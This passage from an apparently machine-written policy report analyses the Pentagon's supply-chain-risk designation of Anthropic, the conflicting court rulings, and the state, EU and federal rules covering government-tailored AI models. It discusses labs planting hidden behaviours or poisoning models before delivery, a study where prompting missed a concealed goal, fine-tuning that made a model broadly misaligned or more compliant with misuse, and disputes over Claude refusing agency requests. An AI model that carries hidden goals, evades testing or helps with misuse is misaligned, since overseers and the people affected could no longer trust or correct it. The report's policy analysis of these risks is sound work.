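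Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei's example of bought data shows where the two sides still disagreed. If an agency legally bought the location records of millions of Americans and used a model to turn them into profiles, an "any lawful use" contract would allow it, while Anthropic's terms would presumably forbid it.

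The Pentagon also objected to letting a company decide such questions. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei noted that these threats were contradictory because they implied that Anthropic was a danger and that Claude was essential.

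Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

### How the government's argument changed

The government at first argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered. In a declaration to the California court on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat this claim and discussed only the risks of new versions.

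By the summer, the government's lawyers were now worried about "model poisoning" and wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They argued that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a new version before delivery so that it reflected the company's own moral and policy judgments.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took the shift as a sign that the government had been looking for reasons to justify a decision it had already made. The later argument is technically much stronger, though, because a lab decides how its next model will behave and the customer might not find a well-hidden change. But it also applies to every other lab, which weakens it. The government told Lin that it singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company.

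The months after the designation were an unplanned test of the fear that Anthropic would interfere with models it had already delivered. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. Anthropic had never had a stronger motive to interfere, yet the government has not reported any interference. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic technology but did not claim to have found anything malicious. This is good evidence that delivered models stay as they are, but it is little evidence of what a resentful supplier might put into a new one.

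### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which different courts review, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. They produced opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
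| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, 2-1 |

The law in the California case covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that this means covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by designating Anthropic to punish it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

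Lin relied mainly on the Pentagon's own testing to address the risk of hidden changes. The government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic, so she had no reason to assume they would. That was a fair reading of the evidence before her, but it doesn't show that the tests are good enough. Prompting alone was not enough to find the concealed goal in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, so the government could have made a stronger technical case.

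The case in Washington went worse for Anthropic from the start. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

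At the hearing in May, some judges set aside the question of access after delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's side to forget about the "kill switch" because the Pentagon was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as calling Claude "a fundamental black box". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned that Anthropic might draw "new red lines".

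Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to passages from Anthropic's later petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the company's motives don't matter.

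Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The court still upheld the designation, finding it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives a similar account of the ruling, saying that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touches the model again.

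The court also relied on two incidents. In one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic had objected that its terms did not allow an operation the Pentagon was considering. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

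Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. The agency was presumably the CDC, where the refusals came from the commercial Claude. As for the operation, Michael told the California court that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. But the appeals court had to decide only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour.

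Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA requires the same kind of malicious intent as the law in the California case. Under that reading, Anthropic would have won, because the majority did not dispute Lin's conclusion that the company had shown no such intent.

Both courts accepted that Anthropic can't access a delivered model but does shape the next one. They disagreed about whether the law treats that influence as a threat. The majority has a point about the practical effect, since a supplier's good intentions don't help a commander whose system refuses a lawful request at a critical moment. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful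 military uses.

The majority's reading seems to have no clear limit. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI also controls the classifiers, so by this definition it "manipulates" its models at least as much as Anthropic does. The law allows the Pentagon to exclude such a supplier but doesn't require it to, so the outcome depends heavily on whom the defense secretary trusts.

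The problem extends beyond AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. According to the National Law Review, the government could use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A lab that wants defence work now has a strong reason to train its models to refuse less, or at least to avoid arguing about refusals in public.

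### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argues that under the majority's reading the law "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet.

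The full court rarely rehears cases, but this request has a better chance than most because the panel was divided and a California court had reached the opposite conclusion on the same facts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

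Meanwhile, the FASCSA designation remains in force, and the Pentagon is not softening its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is much broader than the two uses Anthropic refused to allow in the negotiations, though he may have been describing older terms or those for other products. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said that it did not for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses.

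### Would owning the model solve the problem?

Some proposals for state-built AI call for a model that the government trains from scratch and owns. Such a model would end the argument over contract terms and supply. Officials would also decide what the model refuses and could inspect every record of how it was trained.

But ownership would not remove the influence that worried the D.C. Circuit, because somebody would still have to train the model, probably a contractor or engineers hired away from the same few labs. Whoever chose the training examples could plant a hidden behaviour just as Anthropic could. Lin observed that many suppliers of ordinary defence software could similarly try to slip unwanted functions into an update without being detected. The Pentagon already accepts that risk from its other suppliers.

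The judges' other complaint would also remain. A government model would be just as opaque to the officer using it, and buying the weights would not make its answers more predictable.

So ownership would mostly move the problem to another builder. It would help somewhat if the Pentagon mainly fears a company with its own moral views and a public platform, because government engineers would have less reason to resist the Pentagon's policies. It would help much less against a spy or a careless engineer.

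The Pentagon could get most of the same benefit by taking over only the last stage of training, with cleared staff teaching a pretrained model what to refuse. This would cost a tiny fraction of what pretraining does. The model would still inherit any fault from pretraining, and some labs might not cooperate. OpenAI, for example, says it is not giving the Pentagon models without safety training. The Pentagon wouldn't need a lab's cooperation to use a model with openly available weights, though such a model might be less capable.

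The government could also let the lab do the tailoring and then check its work. The lab would give cleared government testers the parent model and all its fine-tuning examples. The testers would repeat the training and compare their model's behaviour with the delivered model's. The two would never match perfectly, but a large difference on some topic would suggest that the lab had used examples it didn't disclose. This check wouldn't reveal a flaw hidden in the parent model, and the lab would have to share some of its most valuable secrets. It would, however, directly address the government's fear of a secret change before delivery. The law in the California case required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures before it designated Anthropic, and Lin found nothing in the record showing which ones, if any, it had considered.

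## Which laws and outside bodies oversee these models?

No American or European law appears to require anyone other than the lab and its customer to test a tailored model. California's law, and New York's from January 2027, probably cover many of these models on paper, but both make exceptions for federal work. The federal testing programmes are voluntary. Who uses a model and for what usually matters more than how the lab made it.

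| Rule or programme | Does it reach a tailored model? | Does it matter how the lab made the model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably, above 10²⁶ operations, with wide exceptions | Little for a frontier model, but a small model built from scratch escapes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act | Not if its use is exclusively military or for national security | Yes, for other uses: a new pretraining run makes a new model |
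| Federal rules on agencies' use of AI | Not inside a national security system | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | No, but changes call for new tests |
| Federal testing before release | Only if the lab offers the model | No rule |
| White House accord | The wording is broad enough, but the accord is voluntary | No |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer.

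SB 53 would cover the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost comparison, because pretraining it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning it for an agency would add 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.005%, and the law would still cover the result. A small model that a contractor pretrained with 10²³ operations would be at a thousandth of the threshold, so the law would not cover it, whatever it was trained to do. A contractor that fine-tunes another company's model, as Scale AI did with Llama, is probably not covered either, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used itself.

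A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report covers basics such as the model's languages and intended uses. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so delivering it to the Pentagon would normally count. The law makes an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which might cover some prototypes.

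On a plain reading, SB 53 requires a lab that substantially retrains a frontier model for an intelligence agency to publish a report on it. No lab appears to have done so. The labs may consider their changes too small, since the law leaves each large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a "lightly fine-tuned" Sonnet 4.5 wasn't substantially changed, although the fine-tuning made the model cooperate with more misuse than the company intended.

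A lab could also publish very little, because it may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. Even a heavily redacted version would tell the public that the model exists.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, so a federal agency can override the law by contract. If a Pentagon contract forbade a lab to publish anything about a model's abilities, the lab would presumably no longer have to report on them. The public doesn't know whether any contract contains such a clause, because the government has blacked out so much of the ones it released.

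The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this among the exemptions that legislators added by amendment. A lab would therefore not have to assess the danger of a lawful air strike that its model helped plan, but it would still have to consider whether the model might help a rogue employee make a chemical weapon.

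Even without the exemptions, SB 53 would not cover much of what worries critics of military AI. Under the law, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An official who used a tailored model to profile every American at certain protests would cause neither. Legislators wrote the law for pandemics, cyberattacks and runaway AI, and it does little to address abuses of state power.

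Enforcement would be difficult too. SB 53 requires a large developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but Anthropic can't see how agencies use Claude Gov and might never discover one. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, though staff who learned of a danger through classified work could not lawfully give the details to a state official who lacks clearance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a $200 million contract.

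New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that developers will have to report on modified models as well as new ones. The act allows redactions for national security and excludes lawful federal activity from what counts as catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Wiley does not mention an exception like California's for federal contracts, but valid federal law would override the state's rules if the two directly conflicted.

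The Trump administration opposes this kind of state regulation and has set up a Justice Department task force to challenge it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the administration has so far acted through executive orders and proposals, none of which is a statute.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion holds whether the user is an army or a private contractor, and whether or not the system has been modified. If the French armed forces ministry fine-tuned a Mistral model for its intelligence analysts, the act would not cover that system. If the ministry then lent it to a civilian agency for ordinary police work, the act would apply to that use.

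Another reason the EU AI Act doesn't cover American versions such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil is that labs supply them to the US government, not the EU market. A company becomes responsible for a general-purpose model under the act when the model enters that market.

The act matters more for a tailored model that has civilian uses, and the lab's duties then depend on how it made the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run. Anything the original company does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, counts as part of the same model. The company doesn't take on a new set of duties, but it must keep its documents up to date and, if the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, continue assessing that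 risk. A second pretraining run would start a new model, which would need its own documents.

Different rules apply when somebody else modifies the model. The modifier becomes legally responsible for a general-purpose model only if the change is significant, and the Commission's rough test is whether it took more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model:

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 4 × 10²⁵ operations

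To pass that threshold, an agency or contractor would need to train the model on about 13 trillion more tokens, the equivalent of 13 billion two-page cables. The fine-tuning job would reach less than 1/6,000 of the threshold, and continued pretraining on a trillion tokens would reach 7.5%. The one-third test does not apply to a lab that modifies its own model, or to a contractor working on the lab's behalf.

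The threshold can be much lower if the lab keeps its figures secret. When a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of a fixed number. For the most powerful models that number is 10²⁵, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same trillion tokens of continued pretraining would then reach 90% of it, and 1.2 trillion would exceed it. Secrecy about frontier training could therefore make an outside modifier responsible for a change that would otherwise fall far below the threshold.

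A modifier that passed the threshold in this case would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission presumes the same of a version modified this heavily. The modifier's technical documents would need to cover only the change and its new data. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

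The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The test suits changes in what a model can do, which usually need a lot of computing, but it is a poor way to catch changes in what a model will or won't do. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 training examples, which is far below the one-third threshold.

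### Rules for the agencies themselves

M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, sets rules for US civilian agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test this AI before they use it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. The memorandum does not cover AI inside a national security system.

Federal law defines a national security system by what it does. The definition covers systems used for intelligence work, commanding forces or handling classified information, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll. Claude Gov on a classified network is therefore exempt. A tool on GenAI.mil that helped decide which service members received medical treatment might not be, even if it ran on the same model. Fine-tuning the model does not affect the exemption, which depends on what the system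 does.

President Biden tried to fill this gap with a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. An accompanying framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required risk assessments and realistic testing for others. The framework applied to how agencies used AI, so it would have covered both public and tailored models.

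It is unclear how much of this still applies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review everything done under it, but his order did not name the memorandum. Even if the memorandum formally remains in place, agencies could stop following it, and Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" in Pentagon contracts suggests little enthusiasm for limits beyond the law. The framework's bans would be a weak safeguard now unless the administration confirmed that agencies must still obey them.

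Pentagon Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, and OpenAI cites its January 2023 version in its contract. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve most weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own, both before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case.

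This makes OpenAI's contract weaker than it first appears, because its limit on autonomous weapons depends on what law and policy require, and the directive's phrase about judgment leaves commanders a lot of room. The directive is firmer on testing. It requires that a weapon work as intended in realistic conditions and be tested again after changes to confirm that its safety features still work. If a weapon contained a language model, new weights would presumably require those tests, whether the lab had fine-tuned the old model or pretrained a new one.

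But the directive covers weapon systems, and most tailored models aren't part of one. If a chatbot ranks 50 possible targets and an officer approves the list in two minutes, a person has made the decision, so the directive adds few requirements. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, although Claude Gov's terms allowed the Pentagon to use the model for offensive cyber operations.

### What Congress has done

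Congress does not appear to have passed any law specifically on custom AI models for national security. The closest provision is in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which directs the Pentagon to set up a team that will use a common framework to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. The team could in principle examine custom versions, but it would be part of the Pentagon, which is the customer for these models.

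The main proposal on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not released the full text.

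PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, says developers would have to report on substantially changed models, which could include those tailored for national security. Developers could withhold sensitive details from the public but would have to give an under secretary the unredacted report. A federal official would then have a full account of how a lab had changed a model for the military. If that official did not work for the customer, this would be a real improvement on California's system, where the full version stays in the lab's files.

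Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised many investigations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and agencies' use of AI surveillance tools among the likely subjects. Either could lead to questions about Claude Gov or ChatGPT Mil. Congress had still not finished the 2027 defence bill at the start of December, and much of the argument over it concerned exports of AI chips to China.

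Secrecy is less of an obstacle for Congress than for state regulators, because its intelligence and armed services committees can receive classified briefings and demand documents. But the committees may not have enough technical staff to question a lab's test results.

### Who can test the models

The federal government's main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Nothing public indicates that those agreements cover versions made for government.

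In June 2026, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role. The order called for a voluntary programme for "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A lab may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Pillsbury, another law firm, says the access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

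In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

This programme fits tailored models badly. Its 30-day window comes before a model's release to other partners, but a lab may build a government version for one agency and never release it to anyone else. Suppose a lab lets the NSA test a new commercial model in March, then fine-tunes it in June to refuse less. The March results would still be a good guide to the June version's hacking ability, but not to which requests it would refuse. If the lab had instead pretrained the government model from scratch, there would be no March results for it.

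The newest outside check is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed in September 2026. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates the companies have since accepted:

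| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting |

The auditors have no deadlines. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so two labs could hire different firms to check very different things.

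The accord's wording could easily cover government versions. Each company agrees to monitor the "capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Claude Gov is one of Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon deployed it. But Anthropic cannot monitor it on a partner's classified platform, and an auditor hired by Anthropic would have no more access than the company does.

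The auditor could still inspect the company's own copy of the weights and the examples it used for fine-tuning, unless those were classified. That alone would be worthwhile, because an auditor could check, for example, whether Anthropic had found and fixed the cause of the unintended compliance in its February assessment. The accord does not require a company to request such an inspection, and the companies choose their auditors.

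Several important military suppliers did not sign the accord, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Scale AI and Palantir.

### When the customer is also the examiner

The Pentagon has good reasons to carefully test the models it buys. Its staff would suffer first if a model gave wrong coordinates or failed during an operation, and it knows better than a lab what the work involves. On reliability and security, its interests are close to the public's.

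Labs and agencies can disagree about whether a model is too willing to help. When Claude Gov cooperated with more apparent misuse than intended, Anthropic treated it as a problem. An agency that had been complaining about refusals might see the same result as an improvement, or might not look for it. The people most likely to be harmed, such as protesters whose phones an official wants to track, have no part in the tests.

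The NSA's position is especially awkward because it both protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones. It must assess the danger of a model with exceptional hacking ability, but it may also want to use that model. It could delay a warning about a flaw it hoped to exploit, or press a lab for a copy with fewer restrictions. There is no public evidence that it has done either. Excluding the agency would make the tests worse, however, because it has much of the government's expertise in this area.

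The accord has a similar problem at the leadership level. The companies agreed on their deadlines with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One vice chair, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon official who buys from most of the signatories and has called another signatory, Anthropic, a supply chain risk. The task force does not appear to test models itself, but a lab that hopes for contracts has a reason not to annoy the task force's leaders.

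Labs also have conflicts of interest, because they want to sell the model and they pay the auditor. CAISI is better placed than the labs or their government customers, since it neither sells models nor runs military operations. But it belongs to the same administration as the customers, and it depends on the labs' cooperation for any access.

### How much can stay secret?

Governments have serious reasons to keep these models out of public view. Adversaries could guess which countries an agency is watching from a list of the dialects in which its model has improved, and they would learn how to write documents that the model misreads if its failure rate for some kind of document were published. Outside testers would become targets for foreign spies, and getting them security clearances takes time that a military may not have. Armies don't publish the weaknesses of their radars, and it would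 be strange to demand more openness about a model that does equally sensitive work.

That argument justifies secrecy about details much better than secrecy about whether anyone independent has examined the models. The public accepts that it won't see a radar's test results, but those tests follow established methods, and few people worry that a radar will help an official spy on protesters. Language models are newer, and their tests are less reliable. Most faults in a tailored model would come from the commercial model it was built on, so a problem that an agency found and classified might also affect millions of ordinary users.

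A reasonable compromise would be for cleared examiners to test each substantially modified version and report to someone other than the agency that uses it. CAISI could do the technical work, and the congressional committees or an agency's inspector general could receive the full results. The public would get a short statement of which version the examiners tested, what kinds of risk they looked for, and whether they found a serious problem. The tests would need to cover surveillance and unlawful orders, because the existing laws and programmes concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

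This would take some time, though not necessarily much for a lightly fine-tuned version of a model that had already been tested. Independence is a harder problem, because inspectors general serve inside the executive branch and a president can remove them, while congressional committees tend to scrutinize more closely when the other party holds the White House.
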